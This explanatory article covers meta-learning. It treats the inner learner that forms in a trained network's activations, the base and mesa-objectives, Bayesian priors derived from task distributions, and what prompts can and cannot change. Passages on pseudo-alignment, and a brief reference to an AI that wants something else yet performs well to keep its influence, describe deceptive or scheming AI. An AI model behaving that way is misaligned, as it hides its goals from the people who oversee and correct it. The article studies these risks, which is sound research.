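# The implicit prior and objective of a meta-learned inner learner

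## A learner inside a trained network, and three answers about its goal

Meta-learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to build systems that get better at learning, so that after practice on many related tasks they need less experience to master the next one. In memory-based meta-learning, the system is a neural network with a memory. A training algorithm adjusts the network's weights over thousands of tasks and then stops. The weights are the numerical parameters that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. After training, the network can still improve at each new task because its observations change its internal activations, which affect what it does next.

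Designers write down an objective for the training algorithm but not for the learner that ends up inside the network, so what that learner aims at, if anything, is an open question.

### Two loops

The two-armed bandit, a gambling machine with two levers, is the simplest setting in which to see such a learner. Each lever pays 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise. The player knows neither probability, and the game ends after a set number of pulls. Every pull on the worse lever lowers the expected payout, but a player who commits to one lever early may choose the worse one. This is a problem in reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which an agent receives numerical rewards for its actions and learns to act in ways that bring in more reward.

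The outer training loop draws a task at random from a task distribution. For the bandit, a task is a pair of payoff probabilities. The loop then clears the network's memory, lets the network play that machine to the end, and adjusts the weights so that actions that led to high reward become more likely, before drawing another machine. At every pull, the network receives the lever it last pulled, the reward that followed, and the number of the current pull. It never receives the payoff probabilities, so it can beat chance only by using the current machine's payouts.

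In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on this game. Such a network passes its internal state from each step to the next, and this one had only 48 hidden units. They drew both payoff probabilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, allowed 100 pulls per machine, and trained on 20,000 machines. They then fixed the weights and tested the network on 300 new machines. Its regret, the shortfall compared with always pulling the better lever, was lower than that of two standard hand-designed bandit algorithms. It was higher than that of the Bayes-optimal strategy, which has the highest expected return given only what the player has observed. These results average only the best five of 100 training configurations. When the researchers removed only the reward from the network's inputs, performance fell to chance.

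Suppose a new machine's left lever pays 30 percent of the time and its right lever 80 percent. At the first pull, the network's memory is blank, so it has no reason to prefer either lever. A few losses on the left and a few wins on the right shift its activations, and after a while it pulls the right lever nearly every time. If the memory is then cleared and the payoffs are swapped, the same weights lead the network to the left lever, so the preference for the right lever existed only in the activations.

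Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, published the same design in the same month. Their subtitle, *Fast Reinforcement Learning via Slow Reinforcement Learning*, describes the two loops: a slow algorithm changes the weights, and a fast one runs in the activations of the network. They call the whole interaction with one task a trial. (Wang and colleagues call it an episode, and use "trial" for a single pull.) A trial in RL² can contain several episodes. In one experiment the network had to find a target in a random maze, and the maze and the target stayed put for the whole trial, so that a good strategy was to explore in the first episode and go straight to the target in the next. The memory survives from one episode to the next and clears only between trials. The outer loop accordingly maximizes reward over the trial as a whole:

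$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,\,M}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t\Big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the task distribution, $M$ a task drawn from it, $\pi_\theta$ the behaviour of the network with weights $\theta$, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. The outer return is the sum in the brackets, which runs over the whole trial. Since the sum does not restart with each episode, higher rewards in later episodes can make up for a poor first episode if the network uses what it observed in the first.

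The procedure that runs in the activations need not resemble the algorithm that trained the weights. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, the payoff probabilities drifted during play, slowly on some machines and quickly on others. They fitted a simple learning model to the frozen network's choices and found that the network's effective learning rate was higher on the fast-changing machines, although the outer loop's learning rate was zero. In a different task, they trained the weights with a model-free method, which reinforces successful actions without modeling what leads to what. The frozen network's choices still showed the pattern that neuroscientists usually interpret as planning with a model of the task, though Wang and colleagues note that other interpretations are possible.

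The inner learner's behaviour depends heavily on the tasks it was trained on. Duan and colleagues describe the task distribution as a prior, meaning the probabilities an agent assigns to the possible tasks before it has any evidence, and say that training distills this prior into the network. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) developed this into a theory in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, in which the trained network behaves as if it had a probabilistic model of its tasks. According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), the network approximates Bayes-optimal behaviour only if it is expressive enough and training can find the global optimum.

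A network can come to contain a learner without being trained on gambling machines, and without anyone intending to do meta-learning. Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023) lists four ingredients: observations that correlate with reward, observations that correlate with the agent's past actions, a memory that persists, and a distribution of tasks. Conjecture argues that most reinforcement learning supplies all four, because even a single maze with a random starting position amounts to a distribution of tasks. Conjecture concedes that this last point is somewhat pedantic, and it does blur the line between learning a task and merely reacting to it. The post also links learned optimization to in-context learning, in which language models pick up a new pattern from the text in front of them without any change in their weights. *MAGE* (2026) trains language-model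 agents on an objective very close to Duan and colleagues', the expected sum of rewards over several successive episodes, with a memory passed from each episode to the next.

### Base objective and mesa-objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced terms for discussing a trained network's goal. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer under this definition, because the person who designed it did all the searching.

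A training algorithm is an optimizer, since it searches through possible weights. If the network it finds also searches, there are two optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer, choosing *mesa* ("below") as the opposite of *meta* ("above"). The base objective is the criterion by which the base optimizer selects among networks, and the mesa-objective is the criterion by which the mesa-optimizer selects among its own outputs. For the bandit player, the base objective is the expected outer return, and the mesa-objective, if the network has one, is whatever it ranks the levers by. Programmers specify the base objective directly, but the mesa-objective is whatever training happened to find. The two only have to agree on the training data, a point restated in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026).

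A mesa-optimizer is robustly aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective across distributions, including situations unlike those in training. It is pseudo-aligned if the two agree on past training data but not robustly beyond it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent is then placed in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. If it heads for a blue door, it has the intended objective. If it heads just as competently for the red objects, it was already pseudo-aligned during training, though this could not have been detected from its training record.

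They also define a behavioral objective, which an ideal observer could reconstruct from a system's actions alone. Every system has one, since even the bottle cap can count as optimizing for behaving like a bottle cap. An objective that fits the bandit player's choices is therefore not necessarily a mesa-objective.

Hubinger and colleagues discuss the two 2016 papers in their survey of related work, and remark that this sort of meta-learning seemed closer to producing mesa-optimizers than any other machine learning research of the time. They are right to stop short of calling the networks mesa-optimizers, because their definition requires search. A network could play the bandit well by keeping a rough tally for each lever and switching after a certain number of losses, which is learning in the everyday sense but involves no search. Conjecture instead counts any reinforcement learning algorithm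 that runs in a network's activations as learned optimization. It treats learned planning as a further step, for which it found only weak evidence.

### Three things called "the reward"

Much confusion about the goals of such a network comes from the word "reward", which can mean the quantity used to train the weights, a signal the network receives as input, or what the designer wants.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, reward is the only objective built into the training setup, and the network has no access to it. Sam Ringer's essay *Models Don't “Get Reward”* compares the process to asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding from the ones that do. This produces a dog that sits on command, though no dog ever got a biscuit. Alex Turner similarly argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, which doesn't imply that the trained agent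 seeks reward.

The bandit player, by contrast, does receive a reward signal as an input. Wang and colleagues send the same number both to the algorithm that adjusts the weights and to the network, which receives it at the next step. This input has no built-in control over the network, which receives it alongside other inputs and can use it as evidence about the levers. After training, the number is no longer used to adjust the weights, but the network still receives it.

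An engineer can also separate the channels during training. In *What is inner alignment?*, Jan Leike imagines bandits that return an observation $o$ instead of a payout, while the outer loop still trains the weights with a reward $r=f(o)$ that the network never receives. To do well, the network has to form its own representation of $f$. Leike defines inner misalignment as a mismatch between the reward function the network implicitly represents and the one its designers want, on the tasks it meets after training. So a network can represent a reward function without ever having received a reward signal. De Font Reaulx draws a parallel distinction for natural agents, treating reward signals as evidence about a latent quantity of value and arguing that the mind optimizes that quantity rather than the signal.

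The designer's goal can differ from both the training quantity and the reward signal. Suppose the two levers stand for two treatments, and the reward is 1 whenever a patient reports feeling better the same evening. The designer wants patients to recover. A treatment that only dulls the symptoms for a day would score well on both measures, and the network would have no way to discover the problem. Hubinger and colleagues use "outer alignment" for the problem of closing the gap between the designer's goal and the base objective, and "inner alignment" for the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. A network that pursued its training return perfectly would solve only the inner alignment problem.

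### The three answers

One answer is that the inner learner pursues the reward of the task it infers. It uses its observations to infer how probable each task is, and acts to score well on the tasks' reward functions, weighted by those probabilities. Its goal therefore changes from trial to trial, for example from one maze's target to another's after a reset.

Another answer is that the learner pursues the return it was trained on. It has one goal in every trial, which is to maximize the sum of rewards from the first step to the last. Exploring and working out which task it faces are both means to that end.

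Or the learner may have no stable objective. On this view, the weights encode the responses to histories that earned high scores in training. "It is after payouts" is a convenient summary of those responses, but the summary may stop being accurate when the histories change.

During training these come to much the same thing. Write $h$ for the history of the trial so far, $a$ for a possible next action and $R$ for the reward still to come in the trial. Then, by the ordinary rules of probability,

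$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid h,a]=\sum_{M}P(M\mid h)\;\mathbb{E}[R\mid M,h,a]$$

A learner that pursues the outer return chooses the action that maximizes the left side. (Reward already collected doesn't depend on the next action, so it drops out.) A learner that pursues the inferred task reward chooses the action that maximizes the right side, since $P(M\mid h)$ is the probability of each task given the evidence. The two sides are equal, so both learners choose the same action. This holds only if both count reward over the whole remaining trial, with the same discounting. A learner that maximized only the next payout would explore too little, and the outer loop would select against it.

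The outer loop cannot separate either of them from a learner without an objective, because it selects on behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues express the relation between the two objectives, for a mesa-optimizer that acts optimally by its own lights, in two lines:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big]$$

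The mesa-objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$ affects the choice of weights only through the policy $\pi_\theta$, so a collection of habits that produces the same policy gets the same score. Better data doesn't necessarily help. In their toy case, pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, and the base objective depends only on the lamp. In principle, one could infer this from the delay in the reward. But an agent that values button presses and an agent that values lamplight would both press the button as often as they can, so selection based on behavior cannot use that information.

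Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris make the same point about the motivations that highly capable AI systems might develop, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). Training can equally favour the behaviour of an AI that seeks reward, one that wants something else and performs well to keep its influence, and one with a patchwork of drives that each operate in particular contexts. Which of these training produces then depends on what they call implicit priors, which are biases of the training process towards some networks over others, such as those that perform simpler or faster computations. These are separate from the learner's own prior over tasks. Mallen and Shlegeris also expect real training to stop well short of the optimum, which leaves these biases more room to determine the outcome.

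## How the task distribution becomes the learner's prior

Ortega and colleagues derive the learner's prior from the sampled tasks, first for a network that only predicts and then for one that acts. The simplest predictor receives coin tosses one at a time and outputs a probability of heads before each one. Each task is a coin with a particular bias, and the coin changes only between trials.

### From sampled coins to a mixture

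The outer loop scores the predictor by log loss. If the network gave probability $q$ to the outcome that occurred, its loss on that toss is $-\log q$, so a confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one. For a whole sequence $\tau$ the loss is $-\log\pi(\tau)$, where $\pi(\tau)$ is the product of the probabilities that the network gave to the successive outcomes. The expected loss is a sum over tasks:

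$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]=\sum_{M}P(M)\sum_{\tau}P(\tau\mid M)\,\big[-\log\pi(\tau)\big]$$

Here $P(M)$ is the probability that the outer loop draws task $M$, so a coin drawn twice as often in training gets twice the weight. The inner sum averages over the sequences that $M$ can produce.

The outer loop never computes this sum. It draws a coin, tosses it, records the loss and repeats, and the average over many draws approximates the sum. The network receives the tosses but not the identity of the coin. Two different coins can both produce heads, heads, tails, and the network has to give the same forecasts in both cases. The loss therefore depends on the task only through the sequence, and the two sums can change places:

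$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]=-\sum_{\tau}P(\tau)\log\pi(\tau),\qquad P(\tau)=\sum_{M}P(M)\,P(\tau\mid M)$$

The distribution $P(\tau)$ is a mixture of the tasks, weighted by how often training draws each one. It is also the best possible predictor. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) proves this by showing that the expected loss of any predictor $\pi$ exceeds that of the mixture by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $P$ and $\pi$, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise.

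A mixture sounds like a fixed average, but its forecasts change with the evidence. Dividing the mixture's probability for the sequence up to step $t$ by its probability for the sequence up to step $t-1$ gives the forecast for the next observation $x_t$ after the earlier observations $x_{<t}$:

$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_{M}P(M\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid M,x_{<t})$$

This is the posterior predictive distribution, which weights each task's forecast by that task's posterior probability. A coin that fits the tosses well therefore gains weight in the next forecast.

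The sampled data already conform to Bayes' rule, so the training works without any step that applies it. Suppose the outer loop draws a million coins with biases spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and tosses each one four times. About 250,000 of the sequences begin with three heads, and about 200,000 of those continue with a fourth. The sequences that begin with three heads come disproportionately from coins that favour heads, to the degree that Bayes' rule prescribes. A network that fits the frequencies in its training data will therefore forecast heads with probability 4/5 after three heads. Ortega and colleagues call such data "Bayes-filtered".

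The forecast depends on the past, so the network needs a memory. Genewein and colleagues prove that a memoryless model, however expressive, cannot converge to the mixture's forecasts if the tasks include at least two coins with different biases. The memory has to hold a sufficient statistic, a summary from which the network can make the same forecasts as from the full history. For coins, the numbers of heads and tails are enough, so heads-tails and tails-heads can lead to the same memory state. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states in two dimensions. The states formed a lattice much like the one the two counts would produce. Training does not guarantee that the network finds the most compact summary, though, and different random starting weights can lead to different internal mechanisms.

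The derivation requires that the network be expressive enough (realizability), that training find the optimum (convergence), and that the memory start every trial in the same state. If the starting state varied with the coin, it would carry information about the coin that did not come from the tosses. When the starting state is fixed, it corresponds to the prior.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained Transformers on sequences drawn from a 16-symbol alphabet. Each symbol stood for a pair of values that evolved independently, but the table matching symbols to pairs changed from one sequence to the next, so the network had to infer it each time. After 1,024 symbols, the ideal Bayesian predictor did 0.038 bits per symbol worse than a predictor that knew everything about the sequence. For two-layer networks the gap was 0.143 and 0.134 bits, close to the 0.124 bits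 of a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairing. For eight-layer networks with more training, it was 0.040 bits. The smaller networks were trained on the same kind of data but performed more like a learner with a cruder prior.

### Three heads in a row

The Beta distributions are a convenient family of priors over a coin's bias. Beta(1,1) is uniform, while Beta(20,20) concentrates near one half, with about 95 percent of its coins between 0.35 and 0.65. For a prior Beta$(a,b)$, the probability of heads after $n$ tosses with $k$ heads is

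$$P(\text{heads}\mid k\text{ heads in }n)=\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}$$

Two networks with the same architecture, one trained on coins from each distribution, are given three tosses that all land heads. If both have converged, the network trained on Beta(1,1) gives heads a probability of $(1+3)/(2+3)=4/5$. The network trained on Beta(20,20) gives $(20+3)/(40+3)=23/43$, or about 0.53, and would need 60 heads in 60 tosses to reach 4/5. Each forecast is the best available for coins from that network's training distribution.

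A third network, trained on coins with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8 in equal numbers, at first looks almost the same as the first one:

| Coins in training | No tosses yet | After 3 heads | After 10 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Beta(20,20) | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 or 0.8, equally often | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

After ten heads, the first and third networks make different predictions. The third cannot give heads a probability above 0.8, because no coin in its training had a higher probability of heads.

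Trained networks match these calculations closely. Feder and Urbanke trained one two-layer Transformer on the uniform coins and another on the 0.2-or-0.8 coins, then tested both on the same sequences from coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8. Over 256 predictions, the network trained on the 0.2-or-0.8 coins used 2.293 fewer bits than the other. The corresponding exact Bayesian predictors differed by 2.290 bits, so the networks matched the exact difference to well within the sampling error of 0.015 bits.

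### From predicting to acting

For a network that acts, the designer replaces log loss with return. Write $b$ for the learner's belief, meaning the posterior probability $b(M)=P(M\mid h)$ of each task after the history $h$. With $k$ steps left in the trial and no discounting, the highest expected return obtainable from that belief is

$$V_k(b)=\max_a\Big[\sum_M b(M)\,r(M,a)+\sum_o P(o\mid b,a)\,V_{k-1}(b_{a,o})\Big],\qquad V_0=0$$

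Here $r(M,a)$ is the expected reward of action $a$ in task $M$, and $o$ is what the learner observes next, including the reward signal. $P(o\mid b,a)$ is the probability of that observation averaged over the tasks, and $b_{a,o}$ is the belief after a Bayesian update on $o$. If a task has a changing state, such as a position in a maze, the belief has to cover the state as well. The first sum is the action's expected reward under the posterior, and the second is the value of the next belief, which can make an action worthwhile for the information it brings.

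Suppose lever A is known to pay 55 percent of the time, while lever B's payoff probability is newly drawn from the uniform distribution on [0, 1]. With one pull left, A is better, at 0.55 against 0.50. With two pulls left, playing A twice yields 1.10 on average. Pulling B first yields an average of 0.50 on that pull. If B pays, which happens half the time, the learner's estimate for B rises to 2/3 and the learner stays with B. Otherwise the estimate falls to 1/3 and the learner switches to A. The expected total is $0.50+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac12\cdot0.55\approx1.11$, so B is the better first pull.

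The better first choice depends on the prior. If B's payoff probability comes from Beta(20,20), a win raises the estimate only to 21/41, about 0.51, which is still below A's 0.55. The result of trying B therefore wouldn't change the learner's choice for the remaining pull, so A is the better choice from the start.

Only the machine's response can shift the learner's belief about the task. The learner chose the lever from the history alone, without access to the payoff probabilities, so its choice is not evidence about them. Ortega and colleagues formalize this by treating past actions as interventions.

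Convergence is a stronger assumption here than in prediction. The network's forecasts don't affect how a coin lands, but its choice of levers affects a bandit's payouts, and the best policy isn't available in advance to generate the right training data. In Ortega and colleagues' procedure, the network therefore starts with nearly random actions, and training makes its choices more decisive as its value estimates improve. This gives the network time to sample branches that look poor before it commits to a policy.

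Agents trained on the same task distribution get the same prior from the sampled tasks, but the training loss determines how they use it. Suppose an expert who knows each machine's payoffs supplies the correct lever at every step, and the outer loop trains the network by log loss to predict the expert's choice. The network becomes a Thompson sampler, which picks each action with the posterior probability that the expert would pick it. With lever B drawn uniformly, B beats A on 45 percent of machines, so this agent opens with B 45 percent of the time, regardless of how many pulls remain. The Bayes-optimal agent opens with B every time if two pulls remain and never if only one does.

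### What the designer has fixed without writing it down

The program that runs a bandit experiment determines the learner's assumptions in some detail, although it contains no statement of what they should be.

The task distribution determines which machines are possible and how probable each one is, and therefore how the levers' payoff probabilities are related. In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues drew the two payoff probabilities independently, so a loss on the left lever gave no information about the right one. If they had set the right lever's probability to one minus the left's, every loss on the left would have been evidence for a higher payoff probability on the right.

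The length of the trial is also part of the prior, and the two-pull example shows that it can change the best first action. Genewein and colleagues (2023) found that length matters for prediction too. They trained networks to predict streams of coin tosses in which the bias changed without any signal. When the changes came at regular intervals, the networks learned the interval and predicted the changes perfectly. In another set of streams, the most likely times for a change depended on the stream's total length. Networks trained only on streams of 32 tosses did worse on other lengths than networks trained on those lengths.

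The program also fixes how reward relates to the network's other inputs, because the probabilities $P(o\mid M,a)$ cover both. If a chime sounds with every payout and at no other time in the training tasks, the prior contains no task in which it sounds without a payout. The chime is then conclusive evidence of a payout for the learner, even if the designer regarded it as decoration.

The training set-up also determines the learner's attitude to risk. Expected return does not depend on how widely outcomes vary, so a lever that gives a reward of 1 on half of its pulls and 0 on the rest is worth as much as one that always gives 0.5. Ortega and colleagues warn that strategies trained this way are brittle when the model of the world is uncertain. They suggest that an agent trained on an imperfect simulator should explore the real world more cautiously.

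A task distribution can arise without anyone designing it. Ortega and colleagues consider a network that trains on one endless stream from a single source. Because the network's memory is finite, at least one memory state must recur infinitely often. Each return to that state works like a reset, and the source's condition at that moment acts as a newly drawn task. Training on a long enough stretch of the stream therefore amounts to meta-learning. They list this among the open problems of AI safety because the designer cannot easily control what the network will learn.

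### Zero stays at zero

The support of the task distribution matters more than the exact probabilities within it. Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of a task as

$$P(M\mid h)=\frac{P(M)\,P(h\mid M)}{P(h)}$$

If $P(M)=0$, the numerator is zero for every history, however well $M$ explains it. Evidence can only move probability among tasks that already had some. The predictor trained on coins of 0.2 and 0.8 never settles on a fair coin, even after a thousand tosses of one. Each head multiplies its odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by four and each tail divides them by four, so its forecasts keep swinging between 0.2 and 0.8.

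A small prior probability is a much milder handicap. The mixture gives any sequence at least the probability $P(M)\,P(\tau\mid M)$. Its total loss therefore exceeds that of a predictor that knew the task from the start by at most $-\log_2 P(M)$ bits, however long the sequence runs. For a task that comes up once in a thousand draws, the limit is about 10 bits. It grows without bound as the probability approaches zero. (Under a continuous prior every exact bias has probability zero, so the relevant question is whether the biases around it have any. A uniform prior covers a coin of 0.37 even if that exact coin never came up in training.)

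Feder and Urbanke tested how closely a real network stays within such limits. They trained Transformers on sequences whose 64 symbols stood for pairs of independent values, this time with one fixed table. They then scrambled the symbols so that the two values were no longer independent under the old table. A Bayesian predictor confined to the training family can never learn the new pattern, and they calculated that it would lose 2.237 bits per symbol indefinitely. After 1,024 symbols, the Bayesian predictor's loss was 2.299 bits per symbol and the Transformer's was 2.309. Some other networks depart further from their training family on tasks outside it.

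### What a prompt can and cannot reach

If a trained network updates a fixed prior, then a prompt is evidence that can change the posterior but not the prior, which stays in the weights. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) used this to work out for which target tasks a prompt can make the network predict as well as an ideal predictor built for the target.

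In theory, a long enough prompt can always adapt the learner to any single task that had positive probability in training, because some sequence of observations will concentrate the posterior on that task. For the reason given above, no prompt can adapt it to a substantially new task, meaning one that requires behaviour unlike that of any predictor in the mixture.

A less obvious limit is that a prompt may be unable to induce a mixture of tasks, even when each task had support in training. Suppose a network has trained on coins whose probability of heads was uniformly distributed, and the target is a fresh choice in each trial between a coin with probability 0.2 and one with probability 0.8. Any sequence of tosses turns the uniform prior into a posterior with a single peak, so no prompt can produce separate peaks at 0.2 and 0.8. A prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would only point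 to a fair coin.

Genewein and colleagues tested this on a Transformer and a recurrent network, both trained on uniform coins. For the single coin that lands heads with probability 0.2, they tried every possible prompt of six tosses, and none made the networks optimal. Six tosses are too few because even one head and five tails bring the forecast only to 0.25 and leave much uncertainty about the coin's bias. They also tried soft prompts, which are strings of numbers that an optimizer chooses and inserts in place of the network's usual input representations. These numbers need not correspond to any real toss. A soft prompt of length six made both networks optimal on the single coin. For the two-coin mixture, no prompt of either kind was enough. Extending the soft prompts to length 25 didn't help, but retraining the weights did.

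The success on the single coin supports the theory less cleanly than it seems to. Soft prompts are not evidence in the Bayesian sense, since no task could have produced them. Genewein and colleagues found that a soft prompt could make even an *untrained* Transformer, which has no learned prior to update, predict fairly well. The theory correctly predicted the failure on the mixture, but it doesn't explain everything soft prompts can do to a network.

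The limit on mixtures also depends on the prior. If training used only coins with a 1/3 or 2/3 probability of heads, in equal numbers, a prompt with as many heads as tails would preserve the equal mixture of the two. In principle, a prompt could make a predictor with a broad enough prior over computer programs imitate any computable source, though the prompt might have to be extremely long. Large language models may lie somewhere between the coin predictors and this ideal. Nobody has a list of the tasks in their training data, so it is hard to say which targets are new to them.

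### When the learned prior departs from the sampling distribution

The derivation assumes that the outer loop draws a fresh task for every trial. Many experiments instead draw a list of tasks once and reuse it, which leaves two candidates for the learner's prior. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a memorizing predictor, whose prior is over the tasks on the list, from a generalizing predictor, whose prior is over the wider distribution that the list came from. By the argument above, training should produce the memorizing predictor, because the outer loop samples only from the list.

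A network's prior often differs from the distribution of tasks it was trained on. The best-known case is linear regression, in which a network sees pairs of inputs and outputs linked by hidden coefficients and predicts the next output. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) summarizes the finding that a network trained on few tasks behaves as if it were choosing among those tasks. Above a critical number of tasks, it approaches ridge regression, the optimal method for the wider distribution. It then does slightly worse on its training tasks than it could, but much better on new ones. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) reports that experiments indicate task diversity determines which prior a network follows.

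Wurgaft and colleagues explain the shift by a bias towards simple solutions. They trained Transformers on regression, on a classification problem, and on urns from which the network had to predict the next ball. In all three, networks trained on few tasks matched the memorizing predictor and networks trained on many matched the generalizing one. At intermediate numbers, the networks came close to the generalizing predictor early in training and drifted to the memorizing one later. The proposed explanation treats training itself as a choice between the two predictors, with log odds in favour of memorizing of

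$$\eta(N,D)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

Here $N$ is the amount of training and $D$ is the number of tasks. $\Delta L(D)$ is the memorizing predictor's advantage in loss on the training tasks, and $\Delta K(D)^{\beta}$ measures how much more complex that predictor is than the generalizing one. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the formula to the networks' predictions. The memorizing predictor has to store every task, so its complexity grows with $D$, while the generalizing predictor stays the same size. Early in training, the complexity term outweighs the loss term and the network generalizes. The loss term grows with training, and when there are few tasks it soon outweighs the complexity term, so the network switches to memorizing. When there are many tasks, the two predictors give nearly the same predictions, so the advantage in loss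 is small and the switch may take too long to happen in practice.

With only those three constants to fit in each setting, the formula reproduced the networks' predictions very closely, with a mean $R^2$ of 0.97 in regression. It also captured the tendency of wider networks to memorize more. However, its scope is limited. Wurgaft and colleagues chose settings in which two predictors account for nearly all the behaviour, fitted the formula only to sequences from the training tasks, and estimated complexity by compressing the code and data for each predictor, which may be a poor guide to what a Transformer finds simple. Still, the result connects the learner's prior to the training biases that Mallen and Shlegeris describe, since these biases help determine which prior over tasks the network ends up with.

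Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, looked for the same shift by a different method. They had a trained network generate long sequences starting with no observations, feeding each prediction back in as the next observation, and worked out which task each sequence implied. For a network trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases, the implied biases were close to uniform. For a regression network trained on only eight tasks, the implied coefficients clustered around those eight. When the sequences began with a short run of real data, the implied tasks moved from the memorizing posterior towards the generalizing one as the number of training tasks grew. The method relies on the assumption that the generated sequences have the same statistical regularities as the training data, which is hard to verify. On data from new regression tasks, the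 eight-task network matched neither posterior, and they could not determine whether the network or the method was responsible.

A designer may want a prior that differs from the tasks the network will eventually face. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that when training data are scarce, training on tasks that vary in fewer directions than the test tasks can improve test results, because the network learns a few directions well instead of many badly. The benefit fades as the training tasks become more diverse. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that task distributions giving more weight to unusual tasks help a network identify the right task when conditions shift but make it generalize worse from limited data.

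The effective prior can differ from the sampling distribution even in its support. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), Goddard, Smith and colleagues trained Transformers on regression tasks whose ten-coefficient vectors all lay within a set angle of a fixed direction. Networks trained within a narrow angle worked only there. Once the angle reached about 120 degrees, the networks did about equally well in every direction, including those excluded from training. A Bayesian learner with the sampling distribution as its prior could not do this, because its estimate of the coefficients can never leave the permitted region. Goddard and colleagues conclude that the networks generalized because they had failed to fit the Bayes-optimal solution. They leave open what prior, if any, would account for the behaviour.

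## The view that the learner pursues the reward of the task it infers

If training succeeds, the network acts like the agent in the belief-value equation. That equation contains only the rewards of the individual tasks, $r(M,a)$, weighted by the tasks' posterior probabilities. Read literally, it describes a learner that pursues the reward of whichever task it is probably in.

### One set of weights, opposite goals

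The case for this view is strongest when two tasks reward opposite things. Suppose task $M_1$ gives reward $r(a)$ for action $a$, while task $M_2$ gives $-r(a)$. A learner that assigns probability $b$ to $M_1$ and $1-b$ to $M_2$ faces the expected reward

$$b\,r(a)+(1-b)\,\big(-r(a)\big)=(2b-1)\,r(a)$$

At $b=0.9$ this ranks the actions as $M_1$ does, and at $b=0.1$ it ranks them in the reverse order. At $b=0.5$ every action has an expected reward of zero, so the only reason to prefer one is the information it provides. The weights are the same in all three cases. They determine how the learner computes $b$ from evidence, so they seem more like a procedure for finding a goal than a goal.

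Wang and colleagues trained networks on a task with this structure, adapted from Harlow's 1949 experiments with monkeys. The network repeatedly chooses between two pictures on a simulated screen. One picture, picked arbitrarily at the start of the trial, always gives a reward of 1, and the other always gives −1. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the networks on pictures that had never appeared in training, so the weights could not have contained a preference for either picture. The first choice could only be a guess, but from the second choice on, a successfully trained network always chose the rewarded picture, whichever one it had tried first. Even with the best training settings, only 43 percent of runs reached this level with two stacked recurrent layers, and 26 percent with one.

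In that task a single outcome settles which picture pays. When the evidence is noisier, the posterior narrows gradually, and the learner's policy approaches the best policy for the present task. Suppose the learner assigns probability $1-\varepsilon$ to the true task, with $k$ steps left and every reward between 0 and 1. Averaged over the posterior, the Bayes-optimal policy does at least as well as the policy that is best for the true task. Any loss on the true task must therefore be made up on the other tasks, which offer at most $k$ and have a total probability of $\varepsilon$. The expected loss on the true task is then at most

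$$\frac{\varepsilon k}{1-\varepsilon}$$

With ten steps left and one percent of doubt, this comes to about 0.1, out of a possible total of 10.

However, the posterior does not always narrow. In the earlier two-pull example with lever B drawn from Beta(20,20), the Bayes-optimal agent never tries B, so it never finds out whether B is better. The learner gives up immediate reward to identify its task only when it expects to gain more reward later.

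Some researchers build this view into the design of their systems. *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) treats the task's identity as a hidden part of the environment's state that the learner must infer. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes methods that train the inner loop specifically to identify the task, commonly by maximum likelihood. It says that the inner loop's entire purpose can be described as identifying the task, even though the agent ultimately acts to maximize reward. The designers of such systems have separated identifying the task from pursuing its reward. A network trained only on return, like those of Wang and colleagues, may not have this separation.

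### A reinforcement learner in the activations

Wang and colleagues make the stronger claim that their networks' activations come to run "a full-fledged reinforcement learning algorithm". By this they mean that the learned procedure balances exploration against exploitation and improves its own policy in response to rewards. If that is right, the current task's rewards drive the improvement, since the procedure starts afresh with every trial.

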